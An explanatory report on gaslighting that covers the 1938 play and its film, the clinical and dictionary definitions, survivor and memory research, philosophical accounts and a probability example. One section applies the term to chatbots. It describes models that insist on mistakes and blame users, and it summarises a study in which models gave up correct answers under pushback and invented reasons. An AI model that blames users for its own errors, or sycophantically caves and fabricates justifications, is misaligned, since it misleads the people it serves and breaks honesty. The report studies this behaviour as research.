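# Gaslighting by language models: how it differs from persuasion and deception, and how to recognise it

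## What gaslighting means

Gaslighting is psychological manipulation that leads someone to distrust their own memory, perception or judgement. The word comes from a 1938 British stage thriller and its film adaptations. Psychiatrists began using it in the late 1960s, but it stayed rare until the 2010s, when it spread through journalism, politics and ordinary speech. People first applied it to marriages, later to employers, doctors and governments, and now also to AI chatbots, typically when a chatbot insists on a mistake and says the user is at fault.

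Definitions of gaslighting vary. In this report, it means influence that gives a person unwarranted reason to distrust their own memory, perception or judgement. If someone misremembers a date and a friend shows them the diary, they have a good reason to doubt that memory, so the friend has not gaslit them.

### The play and the film

In Patrick Hamilton's play *Gas Light*, which opened in London in December 1938, Jack Manningham tries to convince his wife Bella that she is going mad, while he searches the flat upstairs for the jewels of a woman he murdered. George Cukor's 1944 film renames the couple Gregory and Paula and shows the method in more detail. Gregory gives Paula a brooch, secretly takes it back and scolds her for losing it. Pictures vanish from the walls and he accuses her of hiding them. He plants his watch in her handbag and pretends to find it in front of other guests at a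 recital. When she mentions a letter she has read, he tells her it never existed.

He alters Paula's surroundings and denies doing it. He explains the changes by saying that something is wrong with her: she is forgetful, she steals without knowing it, and her mother died in an asylum. He also keeps her away from company and has the maid take orders only from him, so she has almost nobody else to ask.

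In both the play and the 1944 film, Paula's husband dims the lights by accident, because lighting the lamps upstairs reduces the gas supply to the rest of the house. The dimming is therefore Paula's best evidence. She notices that the lights dim soon after he leaves, but by then she trusts herself so little that she needs a police inspector to confirm it (Michigan Public, *Are you sure you know what 'gaslighting' is?*, 2026). The dimming is often misremembered as deliberate. *From gaslighting to electricity, to gaslighting and social media* (Hilton, 2021), for example, describes the husband as secretly adjusting the lights to torment his wife.

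Scholars still disagree about whether someone can gaslight another person without meaning harm, and a smaller scene near the end of the film bears on this. The cook, trying to protect Paula, tells Gregory that no visitor came to the house and that Paula imagined him. Paula hears this and despairs. The cook means well, but her denial hurts Paula just as Gregory's denials do.

### From the cinema to the clinic

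The first known appearance of the verb in print is in *Culture and Personality*, a 1961 book by the anthropologist Anthony Wallace. He reported a popular belief that one could "gaslight" sane people into psychosis by explaining their own conduct to them as a sign of grave mental illness. He called the belief popular, which suggests the word was already in use. In the version he describes, the gaslighter can do the damage through interpretation alone, without hiding objects such as brooches.

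Doctors used the word differently. In 1969 the psychiatrists Russell Barton and Tony Whitehead published "The gas-light phenomenon" in *The Lancet*, describing three attempts to get a person into a psychiatric hospital on false grounds. One wife tried to pass her husband off as violent so that she could leave with her lover. Another, who wanted her husband's pub, alleged that he was an alcoholic. The manager of a retirement home gave a resident laxatives and then referred her to hospital for dementia and incontinence. All three plots depended on convincing the doctors, and depended less on making the victims doubt themselves. Barton and Whitehead therefore advised colleagues, in a remedy Hilton quotes, to gather information from as many sources as possible, keep a reasonable scepticism, and attend to the patient's own account.

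This institutional sense was still in use in 1982. After a 1972 report in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* described the phenomenon as a modification of Ganser syndrome, a letter to the journal, *Gaslight Phenomenon*, called the comparison puzzling. A patient with Ganser syndrome behaves so as to appear irresponsible, whereas in the gaslight cases a spouse or relative applies that label. *The gaslight syndrome* (1982), a set of case reports in a Canadian psychiatric journal, defined its subject as one spouse's deliberate attempt to have the other declared mentally ill and hospitalised.

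By then psychoanalysts had given the word a more psychological meaning. *Workplace gaslighting* (Popat and Pandey, 2026), a review of how different fields use the term, quotes a 1981 definition by Victor Calef and Edward Weinshel in which one person causes another "to doubt the validity of his or her own judgment". Calef and Weinshel thought the motive was usually unconscious. Their account no longer involves the hospital, and the target is now the victim's confidence in their own mind. Most current definitions come from this sense of the word.

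### What dictionaries and scholars now mean by it

Merriam-Webster made "gaslighting" its Word of the Year for 2022, when searches for it rose by 1,740 per cent. The dictionary has two definitions, both given in PBS's *Gaslighting is Merriam-Webster's 2022 word of the year*. The narrower one is manipulation, usually over a long period, that makes victims question "the validity of their own thoughts, perception of reality, or memories" and typically leaves them confused, less confident and dependent on the manipulator. The broader one is "grossly misleading someone especially for one's own advantage".

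The broad and narrow senses of "gaslighting" differ greatly. A dealer who winds back a car's mileage counter has gaslit the buyer in the broad sense, even though the buyer still fully trusts their own eyes and memory. The older word "fraud" already covers this case.

Other reference works keep to the narrow sense. The American Heritage Dictionary's *gaslight* entry defines the verb as manipulating people so that they question their memories, perception or sanity. The American Psychological Association's dictionary defines it similarly, and adds that the term once meant manipulation extreme enough to cause mental illness or to justify committing someone. Karolinska Institutet's *Gaslighting* entry gives the medical indexing definition, which classes gaslighting as emotional or psychological abuse. It notes that a group can be the perpetrator and that gaslighting often exploits gender stereotypes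 and institutional inequalities.

Scholars have further widened the range of perpetrators. Popat and Pandey collected definitions in which the gaslighter is a hospital, an employer or a national government. One of these, "black box gaslighting", is a close precursor to the chatbot case. In it, online platforms use their authority over their own algorithms to undermine users' confidence in what they know about those algorithms.

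### The complaint of overuse

Several people who study gaslighting think the public now uses the word for almost any quarrel. The psychoanalyst Robin Stern told Michigan Public that "gaslighting is not a disagreement." The philosopher Kate Abramson warned that if people call everything gaslighting, nobody will take real cases seriously.

The same report opens with the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's accusation, in March 2026, that President Trump was gaslighting Americans about fuel prices. Trump had written that the United States, as the largest oil producer, makes a lot of money when oil prices rise. Whether or not it is true, this is a claim about who gains from expensive oil. It gives motorists no reason to think their own memory or judgement is defective, even if they know from prices at the pump that they are worse off. The post could therefore count as gaslighting only under Merriam-Webster's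 broad definition.

Academic usage is not much more consistent. Adair (2025), in *Defining Gaslighting in Gender-Based Violence*, reviewed 97 scholarly works and found that they defined the term inconsistently and used it interchangeably with "manipulation" (30 works), "psychological abuse" (22) and other labels. Adair also criticises the "warning signs" checklists common online for mostly listing behaviours found in psychological abuse generally and leaving out what makes gaslighting distinctive.

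*A Computational Analysis of the Emergence of Therapy-speak in Social Media* (Iacob and Uban, 2026) offers some evidence on whether the meaning of "gaslighting" has widened. The study covers 13 psychology-related words in psychology journal abstracts, general Reddit comments, and comments from Reddit's psychology forums. For each year from 2010, it measures how similar the passages around a word are to one another. Falling similarity means that the word is used in more varied contexts. "Gaslighting" and "psychopath" were the only two words whose contexts broadened in all three collections.

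The result is shaky for "gaslighting", though. The yearly values fluctuated, most of all in the journal abstracts, and Iacob and Uban describe the word as absent from the specialist collection in their conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with a measured trend there. The word can also spread to broader contexts while still being used correctly, as when people apply it carefully to offices and hospitals as well as marriages.

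### Five features, and which of them are required

The table lists the features this report uses to compare cases. Each count is the number of works in Adair's review that describe something similar. The counts reflect what scholars chose to mention in a literature about gender-based violence, so they don't measure how often victims experience each feature.

| Feature | Meaning | Nearest category in Adair, with number of works |
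|---|---|---|
| Denial | Contradicting what a person saw, remembers or was told | Denying or dismissing abuse: 58 |
| Reframing | Leaving the facts in place but changing what they are said to mean, often so that the fault lies in the person | Victim blaming and role reversal: 45 |
| Loss of self-trust | Losing the working confidence that one's memory, senses and reasoning are reliable | Self-doubt or loss of confidence: 50 |
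| Trusted source | The pressure comes from someone whose word carries weight with the person | No direct match; exerting power and control: 37 |
| Repetition | The pressure returns again and again | Long-term or repetitive manipulation: 19 |

Scholars disagree most sharply about whether gaslighting requires a loss of self-trust. Adair holds that tactics count as gaslighting only if they affect the victim, since this effect distinguishes gaslighting from disagreement or dismissal. Popat and Pandey separate the act from the experience. In their view, a supervisor who belittles an employee's account of events can be gaslighting even if the employee never wavers, because people react differently to the same behaviour. The working definition is closer to Popat and Pandey's. It requires that someone gave a person unwarranted reason for self-doubt, but not that the person came to doubt themselves.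 This makes it easier to apply when the only evidence is a transcript, which records what each side wrote but only sometimes what either came to believe. However, under this definition a serious term can also apply to an exchange that harmed nobody.

Whether gaslighting requires a trusted source is nearly as contentious. Most of the definitions that Popat and Pandey collected mention a power imbalance, and some philosophers include the hearer's trust in the definition itself. Popat and Pandey treat power as a condition of the effect, and they allow that a subordinate may gaslight a boss. Trust can also come from something other than rank, as when Paula believes Gregory because she married him.

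Repetition has the weakest case for being part of the definition. Merriam-Webster's entry qualifies it with "usually", and fewer than a fifth of the works in Adair's review mention it. A single remark can meet the working definition, although it will rarely destroy someone's confidence in their own memory.

Denial and reframing often occur together, as they do in the film, but neither seems necessary. Wallace's 1961 example uses only reframing. Denial alone is often innocent, since people contradict each other's memories every day and one of them is usually wrong.

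The table omits intention because experts disagree so widely about it. In the Michigan Public report, Stern calls gaslighting a deliberate effort, while the sociologist Paige Sweet says that gaslighters more often act defensively, to hold on to power in a situation, than out of pure malice. Adair leaves motive out of the definition. This disagreement matters a great deal for chatbots, because it is far from obvious what it would mean for one to intend anything.

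### Language models, and the two directions of the word

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. It writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a product that lets users converse with a language model.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that whoever deploys the model gives it, usually without showing the user. A user may therefore be arguing with a chatbot about something that a third party has told it to maintain. The context window is the text that the model can take into account when it writes its next reply. In a very long conversation, the earliest messages may fall outside it, and the model may then deny having written something that the user remembers correctly. Unlike Paula, the user can often scroll up and check.

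Many technical papers on gaslighting and AI use the word for the reverse case, in which a user talks a model out of a correct answer. In a typical study, *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked three models questions about images and met each correct answer with a confident contradiction such as "No, that's incorrect. Please verify your answer." One model correctly counted four people wearing hats, but after the objection it changed its answer to five and invented a reason. Such reversals cut average accuracy by 25 to 29 percentage points. The same group had previously published a test called GaslightingBench.

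By the definitions above, this is a loose use of "gaslighting", even setting aside that the target is a program. In the sample objection, the user says that the model's answer is wrong and asks it to look again, without suggesting that its memory or reasoning is defective. Said once to a person, the same words would be an ordinary, mistaken objection. Zhu and colleagues themselves relate the behaviour to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and that is the better name for it. Such results show how easily a user can get a model to abandon a correct answer, but they do not measure how often a model leads a person to distrust their own mind, which is the subject here.

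## How a person comes to doubt their own memory and judgement

Nobody can fully check their own memory just by thinking about it, because the check itself relies on memory. So people turn to others, especially those closest to them, to confirm what happened and what it meant. This is usually sensible. Researchers who study gaslighting ask how this reliance on others can lead someone with a good memory to stop believing it.

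### Gaslighting as something the target learns

*A Theoretical Framework for Studying the Phenomenon of Gaslighting* (Klein, Wood and Bartz, 2025) gives the most detailed account. Earlier explanations, such as Calef and Weinshel's, came from psychoanalysis, which Klein, Wood and Bartz regard as impossible to test. They start instead from prediction error minimisation, the theory that the mind constantly predicts what will happen next and adjusts its picture of the world when a prediction fails. Someone who reaches for their keys and finds the hook empty has had a prediction error and will look for an explanation.

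Applied to gaslighting, the theory has four steps:

1. The target trusts someone close to them and expects that person to behave in certain ways.
2. That person does something surprising. They might contradict what they said yesterday, or secretly move an object.
3. The target looks for an explanation. Either something is wrong with the other person, or the target has made a mistake. The gaslighter suggests the second, openly or by hints.
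4. The target accepts this and comes to think slightly less of their own grip on reality. With each repetition, the same explanation becomes easier to believe.

Gregory's treatment of Paula over the brooch follows this sequence. She expects to find the brooch in her handbag, but it is gone. Gregory, the husband she trusts, tells her that she loses things, so when the pictures vanish, she already has his explanation.

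In Popat and Pandey's summary of the theory, the target accepts the explanation in the third step because people in close relationships hold firmly to the belief that the other person is trustworthy, so they revise their view of themselves first. Klein, Wood and Bartz support this with existing theories about how people depend on those close to them. These include attachment theory, which deals with emotional bonds, and shared reality theory, which holds that people feel surer of an experience when someone else shares it. Klein and colleagues propose that gaslighting exploits these normal processes in an abnormal situation.

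If so, a target needs no special weakness. Klein said in McGill University's *Researchers delve into how gaslighting works* (2025) that it could happen to anyone "so long as they're trusting the wrong person", though later research might find that some people are more susceptible, for example because of past trauma. Popat and Pandey cite one hint of this, a dissertation that linked susceptibility to neuroticism and to difficulty tolerating uncertainty. They also describe a rival sociological account, in which gaslighting works mainly because the gaslighter can exploit inequalities of gender, race or class. The two accounts are compatible, since inequality may be one reason why a person's word carries so much weight.

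Klein, Wood and Bartz built their theory from other theories, and they present its central claims as hypotheses. Klein said he hoped future research would validate its components. Existing evidence is relevant to some of the steps, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

### What survivors report

Some of the evidence comes from *A qualitative analysis of gaslighting in romantic relationships* (Klein, Li and Wood, 2023), which collected written accounts from 65 people who believed that a romantic partner had gaslit them. They were aged 18 to 69, and 48 were women. The team recruited them through Reddit and Facebook, as Klein explains in an article for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists. They answered 15 open-ended questions online about how the relationship developed, particular incidents, and how far they had recovered, according to Medical Xpress' *Gaslighting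 relationship survivor survey highlights understudied form of emotional abuse* (2023).

Most of the relationships began with "love-bombing", an early period of intense affection, gifts and extravagant plans. Every participant described insults, often implying a weak grip on reality, such as "crazy", "stupid" or "overly emotional". Some partners phrased these remarks as concern. Participants found it hard to predict whether their partner would be affectionate or angry, and their partners blamed them for things they had not done. Many partners tried to isolate them, often starting by criticising their friends and family.

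The researchers identified two main motives, which McGill University summarises as avoiding accountability for bad behaviour, such as infidelity, and controlling the victim. Afterwards, participants had a diminished sense of self, and were more guarded and less trusting of other people. A minority felt they had come out of it with a clearer sense of who they were, while some had not recovered at all. Participants most often said that spending time with other people had helped.

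These accounts fit the theory well. Love-bombing could build the trust that the first step depends on, and unpredictable behaviour could create the surprises. The insults serve as an explanation for those surprises, and isolation removes the people who might offer a different one. But Klein led both projects, so the fit is not an independent test of the theory.

The survey also has a selection problem. People who answer an advertisement for victims of gaslighting have already concluded that their partner was at fault, and anyone still convinced that their own memory was to blame would be unlikely to reply. The survey did not include the partners' accounts. It also had no comparison group, so it cannot show which of these features are more common in gaslighting than in other abusive relationships.

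*Understanding Gaslighting*, a second study, surveyed 250 young adults about their experiences. People who reported more severe, frequent and long-lasting gaslighting also reported more trouble with their memory in general, including for events unrelated to the gaslighting. The theory would predict this, because it holds that targets draw conclusions about their own competence as well as about single events. However, this is a correlation between self-reports, so people who already doubted their memory may have been easier to gaslight, or quicker to interpret past arguments as gaslighting.

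### What experiments have tested

Lillian Darke and colleagues at the University of Sydney tested denial directly on real couples. QOSHE's *How Gaslighters Con Their Partners into Believing Them* (2026) describes the experiment, which took four sessions. The partners first chose shared memories, such as a dinner together, without telling each other the details. The experimenter then randomly picked one partner from each couple to play the gaslighter, who read out false details and insisted they were correct. When both partners filled in the memory questionnaire again, slightly more than a quarter of the targets had changed their recollection to match the false version. Others kept their own version but said they were no longer sure of it.

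So a single denial by a trusted person can shake someone's memory of an event they lived through. It is less clear whether the targets' memories changed, because couples also have a social reason to agree, and some targets may just have gone along with their partners. The experiment also left out two parts of the theory. The instructions, as described, told partners to insist on the false details but did not tell them to blame the target's mind, and there was only one such session, so the experiment could not show the effect of repetition. *Why Trauma Recovery Feels Like a War for Your Past*, a summary by the counselling practice Manhattan Mental Health Counseling, adds that the targets' mood and self-esteem did not change as expected if the denial had simply worn down their confidence.

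Memory researchers use the term "non-believed memory" for a related effect, in which someone still remembers an event vividly but no longer believes it happened. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, a 2025 paper, notes that people who contradict someone's memory can change the belief more easily than the recollection. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* describes an earlier attempt to produce the effect in a laboratory. The difference between remembering and believing helps explain how Paula can remember the letter clearly and still think she imagined it. A gaslighter can persuade her to stop relying on a memory without erasing or replacing it.

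Other researchers have tried to undermine trust in memory as a whole. Dudek and Polczyk (2025), in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, did this with about half of their 279 participants. These participants first had to recall eight events from early childhood, which is hard enough to make people think their memory is poor. They then studied 60 words for two minutes, wrote down as many as they could, and received false feedback on the computer that they had done badly compared with others. Finally, they read vague statements about memory that would seem true of almost anyone, such as that they often had a word on the tip of their tongue.

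Dudek and Polczyk tested whether people who distrusted their memory would be more easily misled by their own imagination. Imagining a childhood event tends to make people more confident that it happened. The procedure did not strengthen this effect in the way they had predicted, and people who habitually distrusted their memory were no more prone to it than anyone else. An earlier experiment that they describe, by van Bergen and Jelicic, also found no increase in the effect, though its method closely resembled gaslighting. The experimenters asked students why they had recalled so few childhood events or, if a student had recalled all eight events, why there was so little detail. They also asked whether a concussion might explain the poor performance.

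These results suggest that a person can lose confidence in their memory without becoming more prone to every kind of memory error. They may still become more likely to accept another person's version of events, as people who distrusted their memory did in earlier work cited by Dudek and Polczyk. Dudek and Polczyk also recount the case of Paul Ingram, who confessed under interrogation to abusing his daughters. Because he believed his daughters would not lie, he came to doubt his own memory and accepted that he could have repressed memories of abuse. He then visualised scenes that detectives suggested, and described crimes that, in Dudek and Polczyk's account, never took place. His case closely resembles the third and fourth steps of the theory, though one case cannot establish how often this happens.

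### When it is reasonable to defer

Ingram's first step was not foolish, because a father has good reason to believe his daughters and people sometimes do forget. The philosopher Andrew Spear asks when someone in this position ought to give way. In *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* (2019), he argues that people are entitled to trust their own memory, senses and reasoning without first proving them reliable, which they could not do without using those same faculties. But evidence can defeat this trust.

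Evidence can defeat a belief in two ways. Suppose someone believes that the French Revolution began in 1778. If a historian tells them that it began in 1789, they have a reason to think the belief is false. Philosophers call this a rebutting defeater. If they discover that the website where they read the date is full of errors, they lose their reason for holding the belief without learning that it is false. This is an undercutting defeater. "There was no letter" is an attempt to rebut one memory, while "You imagine things" is an attempt to undercut it that also casts doubt on everything else the person remembers.

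Spear compares the victim's position to a disagreement between peers, two people who regard each other as about equally informed and capable. Philosophers are divided on whether a peer's disagreement alone should make someone less confident. In gaslighting, the disagreement is about whether the victim can judge properly at all. She can go on trusting herself or the gaslighter, but she cannot fully trust both.

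People should sometimes defer to others about their own memory and judgement. Spear's example is a person whose doctors diagnose early Alzheimer's disease, and whose friends and family confirm it with specific things the person has recently done. Dismissing this would be arrogant, although the person should distrust themselves only as far as the evidence justifies. Deferring within a narrow area is also fine, for instance to someone who sees better or is better at mathematics. But according to Spear, only evidence that one's judgement is unreliable can justify giving up trust in oneself in general. Wanting to save a marriage or avoid a quarrel is a reason to stop arguing, but it isn't evidence about whether one's memory works.

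Here he disagrees with Kate Abramson, whose 2014 analysis he otherwise largely accepts. Abramson thinks that gaslighters make demands, such as "don't be paranoid", rather than really offering reasons, and that the victim complies because of an open or implied threat, such as losing the relationship. Her main example is the 1952 film *Pat and Mike*, in which a golfer's fiancé wants her to give up her career. After she loses a tournament, he tells her to let him take charge. When she asks for time to think, he warns her not to "think it under" and opens his newspaper.

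Spear replies that a threat can change what someone does but cannot by itself make them believe they are incompetent. The victim must also think the gaslighter sees the situation more clearly than she does. This seems right about belief, and it fits the theory of Klein, Wood and Bartz, which also depends on trust. Abramson's point still matters in practice because, as Spear accepts, fear can cloud the victim's view of how reliable the gaslighter is. An observer who sees only the surrender also may not be able to tell whether the victim was persuaded or frightened.

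Spear's rule offers less protection when the gaslighter fabricates evidence. Gregory gives Paula what looks like the same sort of evidence that the Alzheimer's patient has: repeated lapses, with objects turning up where she does not remember putting them. Given what she knows, the evidence may favour distrusting herself. Her reasoning may be sound and still lead her to a false conclusion, because Gregory has tampered with the evidence. As a possible way out, Spear draws on the philosopher Robert Pasnau to argue that trust in oneself is valuable in its own right. A person may therefore reasonably keep it despite some contrary evidence, though Spear does not say how much.

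He does think some victims are partly responsible for giving in, if they had good enough reasons to trust themselves and were psychologically able to act on those reasons. He adds that many victims do not meet these conditions, and that the gaslighter is no less to blame when they do.

### A worked example

This example, made up for this report, shows how sound reasoning can lead to unwarranted self-doubt. Victims may not actually calculate like this.

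Anna and Ben disagree about a yes/no matter, such as whether Anna locked the door last night. Let *u* be the probability that Anna is right about such things, and *s* the probability that Ben is. Assume that their errors are independent, so that one being wrong makes the other neither more nor less likely to be wrong. Since they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that Anna is right and Ben wrong is *u*(1 − *s*). The probability that Ben is right and Anna wrong is *s*(1 − *u*). Therefore:

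P(Anna is right) = *u*(1 − *s*) / [*u*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *u*)]

Suppose that Anna is right 95 per cent of the time and disagrees with Ben. If she thinks Ben is right 90 per cent of the time, she should still be 68 per cent confident that she is right. If she thinks he is right 99 per cent of the time, her confidence should fall to 16 per cent, even though her memory is just as good and only her opinion of Ben is different.

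So far, Anna doubts only one memory, but she may also start to doubt her memory in general. Say she begins 90 per cent sure that her memory is good, meaning right 95 per cent of the time, and gives a 10 per cent chance that it is poor, meaning right only 60 per cent of the time. She still believes Ben is right 99 per cent of the time. If her memory is good, they should disagree on 5.9 per cent of occasions. If it is poor, they should disagree on 40.2 per cent. Each disagreement therefore multiplies the odds that her memory is poor by 6.8. After one denial, the probability that it is poor rises from 10 to 43 per cent. A second denial raises it to 84 per cent and a third to 97 per cent.

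Anna's arithmetic is correct, but Ben may have lied all three times. The result depends heavily on her never reconsidering how much to trust him. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a paper in economic theory, points out that the standard model of learning from evidence assumes complete trust in the source, whereas people grow suspicious when a message is unlikely. Someone who gets a text asking for money may suspect a scam if it comes from an acquaintance, but may worry about the sender if it comes from a relative. Closeness delays suspicion, much as Klein, Wood and Bartz suppose.

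Even a slight suspicion of Ben makes a large difference to how much Anna should doubt her memory. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Ben contradicts her whatever the truth is. The table shows the probability she should give to her memory being poor, with and without that suspicion. The last column shows the probability after she finds a record, such as a dated photograph, proving that she was right in the third dispute.

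| Anna's view of Ben | At the start | After 1 denial | After 2 denials | After 3 denials | After finding the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time, with no suspicion | 10% | 43% | 84% | 97% | 77% |
| The same, but with a 1% suspicion that he always contradicts her | 10% | 40% | 58% | 45% | 8% |

If Anna has this suspicion, the third denial makes her trust her memory more, because a reliable Ben would rarely contradict her three times in a row, even if her memory were poor. By then she should think it 60 per cent likely that he contradicts her regardless of the truth.

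The calculation also assumes that the three denials are separate pieces of evidence. If Ben denies the same event three times, Anna has learned little more than she did the first time, and the figure should stay near 43 per cent. Friends who repeat what Ben told them add no evidence either. Third, the calculation counts only disputes. Each time Anna and Ben remember something the same way, she gains evidence that her memory is good, and slightly more than four such agreements cancel out one denial. If she forgets these agreements and remembers only the disputes, she will judge her memory too harshly.

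The record settles the third dispute whatever Anna thinks of Ben, but its effect on her confidence in her memory depends on whether she lets it change her opinion of him. If she started with no suspicion at all that Ben contradicts her regardless of the truth, she has to treat this as the one time in a hundred that he was wrong, and she still thinks her memory is probably poor. If she started with a 1 per cent suspicion, the same record should make her 99 per cent sure that he does this, and more confident in her memory than she was before his first denial.

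This works only if Ben could not have tampered with the record. Gregory's watch, found in Paula's handbag, looked like proof as well.

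## Where honest disagreement ends, and whether gaslighting needs an intention

Ben may have lied to Anna about the door, or he may have misremembered it himself. Her first calculation is the same either way, because it depends on how often he is right and not on what he wants. Some philosophers think a gaslighter must have an aim, such as ending all disagreement or gaining power over the other person. Others think it is enough that Ben forces a certain kind of choice on Anna. If gaslighting needs an aim, a chatbot may be incapable of it, however much harm its answers do.

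### Accounts that start from the gaslighter's aim

Kate Abramson gives the best-known account of the gaslighter's aim. In a 2014 article, quoted and criticised in *Moral Gaslighting* (Manne, 2023), she describes gaslighting as emotional manipulation in which the gaslighter tries, "consciously or not", to make someone feel that her reactions, perceptions, memories or beliefs are "not just mistaken, but utterly without grounds". Someone who only disagrees with a friend thinks the friend is wrong about something, whereas a gaslighter wants the friend to feel unfit to hold a view at all. *On Gaslighting* (Abramson, 2024) adds that the gaslighter also wants the friend to actually become unfit.

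She thinks gaslighters do this because they cannot tolerate even the possibility of a challenge. Unlike a merely stubborn man, who ignores the evidence against him, a gaslighter tries to destroy the independent point of view from which anyone could object. The words "consciously or not" mean that he needs no plan and may not realise what he is doing, but he must have the desire.

Manne thinks this describes only extreme cases. One of Abramson's own examples, Jean-Paul Sartre's treatment of Simone de Beauvoir, shows the difficulty. The less de Beauvoir thought of her own philosophical ability, the more she would admire Sartre's. But if she came to doubt that she could think at all, she could no longer appreciate his work. Abramson concludes that gaslighters have conflicting desires. Manne's simpler explanation is that some of them want an opponent who always loses.

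Manne also describes a woman whose partner, an alcoholic, had started drinking again. He denied it for months, blamed the signs on past trauma, and said that her mistrust was endangering his recovery. She came to doubt her judgement and her character until he finally admitted it. Manne calls this moral gaslighting, because he made her feel like a bad person rather than an insane one. He acted out of shame and wanted her to give up one belief, not to wreck her mind. Manne concludes that gaslighting can be unintentional, but this case shows only that it can happen without malice, since the man knew he was drinking and meant her to stop asking.

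Bagnoli (2023), in *Normative Isolation*, proposes a different aim, domination. She distinguishes trust in one's own abilities from self-respect, by which she means seeing oneself as entitled to make claims that others should take seriously. People in an honest argument may lose confidence about the matter in dispute but keep their self-respect, which is what gaslighting attacks. Gregory offers Paula evidence, as people do in ordinary arguments, but he does it to make her accept him as the only authority in the house. Bagnoli contrasts this with a threat, where someone who hands over money at gunpoint still knows that the money is hers. Paula stops believing she has any standing to object.

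Bagnoli's example of honest disagreement comes from the 2013 film *Philomena*. Nuns in a convent shame a young unmarried mother into giving up her son. In old age she forgives them, and a journalist helping her look for her son suspects that her forgiveness reflects the nuns' judgement more than her own. Bagnoli warns that helpers who second-guess victims can add to their troubles, but she still regards this as honest disagreement because the journalist is not trying to rule the mother.

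Bagnoli says her argument does not depend on gaslighting being intentional. Gaslighters may be ambivalent, or may persuade themselves that they are protecting the victim. But she holds that the aim of domination separates gaslighting from mere prejudice or disbelief. So for both Abramson and Bagnoli, a gaslighter must have some aim, even if he hides it from himself. Neither account would count the well-meaning cook who tells Gregory that Paula imagined her visitor as a gaslighter.

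### The dilemma without the aim

The philosopher Kirk-Giannini, in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, a theory he published in 2023, starts from the victim's position instead. When Jack tells Bella that she cannot trust what she sees of the gaslights, she has two options. If she believes him, she must conclude that something is seriously wrong with the way she forms beliefs. If she does not, she must conclude that her husband is untrustworthy, which will probably end the marriage. Kirk-Giannini thinks this dilemma is characteristic of gaslighting. In plain words, his four conditions are:

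1. The speaker intentionally tells the hearer something.
2. The hearer knows that, if it is true, she has good reason to think she lacks some basic competence, such as seeing what is in front of her. The speaker is in a position to know this too.
3. The speaker does not know that the claim is true, and does not know that the hearer lacks the competence.
4. The hearer gives the speaker's word significant weight.

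The only intention this standard requires is an intention to communicate. Its condition about knowledge exempts people who are right and have good grounds, such as the doctors in Spear's Alzheimer's example, but not people who are sincerely mistaken. The cook therefore probably does gaslight Paula by this standard.

Kirk-Giannini's main argument relies on a story that Abramson herself uses. A woman left her field of philosophy after people repeatedly ignored or excluded her in small ways. When she gave fellow graduate students examples, they went through each one and "demonstrated" that she had misinterpreted it or overreacted. Readers recognise this as gaslighting although the story does not mention the students' motives. Kirk-Giannini thinks readers would still call it gaslighting if they learned that the students had no wish to control her and were just being contrary. If he is right,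 the students' motives cannot be what makes it gaslighting.

This depends on intuitions about a very short story. Readers may assume a motive, such as sexism, even when told to set motives aside. Kirk-Giannini also makes a practical argument that observers can rarely prove what a speaker wanted. He advises people to ask, before dismissing someone's account of her own experience, whether they are better placed to know what happened.

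Podosky (2021), in *Gaslighting, First- and Second-Order*, gives another account based on a speaker's words rather than his purpose. In what he calls first-order gaslighting, two people disagree about whether a shared concept applies to something, and the speaker's words are apt to make the hearer doubt her ability to interpret the world. Because the words need only be apt to cause this doubt, they can still count as gaslighting if the hearer happens to resist.

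### Does every disagreement then count?

Whenever one person contradicts another, the hearer must either change her mind or conclude that the speaker is wrong. This looks like a small version of Bella's dilemma, so an account of gaslighting based on that dilemma could make every argument count as gaslighting.

Kirk-Giannini first distinguished gaslighting from honest disagreement by limiting it to doubts about "basic" competence. A palaeontologist who calls a colleague's theory of dinosaur extinction implausible is not gaslighting her, because forming such a theory takes more than basic competence. He said the same about disagreements over evidence that is hard to interpret. Suppose Professor Plum smirks during a talk, and one colleague thinks he has a devastating objection while another thinks he has stolen a bottle of the reception wine. Neither colleague gives the other reason to doubt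 her eyesight.

Hill (2024), in *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement*, replied with a new version of the graduate student's story. A philosopher named Paula says that people in her field ignore her because she is a woman, and supports this with complicated statistics. Her peers know she is right, but they tell her that women have all the basic competences and cannot do advanced statistical reasoning. She begins to wonder whether they are right. This plainly looks like gaslighting, but the 2023 conditions exclude it because advanced statistics is not a basic competence. Kirk-Giannini had argued that motives are irrelevant because the original story does not mention them. Hill replied that the story does not mention which competence the students questioned either, so by the same reasoning the competence need not be basic.

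Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, accepts the counterexample and removes the word "basic". To exclude ordinary disagreements, he relies on what he calls a strong challenge, a claim that, if true, would be good evidence that the hearer lacks competence in some domain. Paula's peers claim that women cannot do advanced statistics. If that were true, Paula could not do it either, so their claim is the strongest possible challenge. The palaeontologist's critic makes no strong challenge, because a fully competent palaeontologist can miss a flaw in a paper or rely too heavily on one source of evidence.

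Suppose someone is looking at a large yellow vase in ideal conditions, and a companion tries to convince her that it is blue. People rarely misjudge a colour so badly in such conditions, so even one such mistake would be good evidence that her vision is faulty. Kirk-Giannini therefore counts the companion's attempt as gaslighting, though it disputes only one fact.

Some invented figures show how much these cases differ. They start from a 1 per cent chance that the hearer lacks the competence in question. The last column gives that chance after she learns that she did make the mistake.

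| The mistake | How often a competent person makes it | How often an incompetent person makes it | Chance that she lacks the competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the wrong theory about the dinosaurs | 40% | 80% | 2% |
| Getting a hard sum wrong on paper | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Seeing a blue vase as yellow in ideal conditions | 0.001% | 10% | 99% |

Kirk-Giannini leaves open exactly what makes a challenge strong. The vase and the dinosaurs are easy to classify under almost any threshold, but many disputes about memory fall between them. People are more likely to forget whether they locked a door than whether they were at their own wedding.

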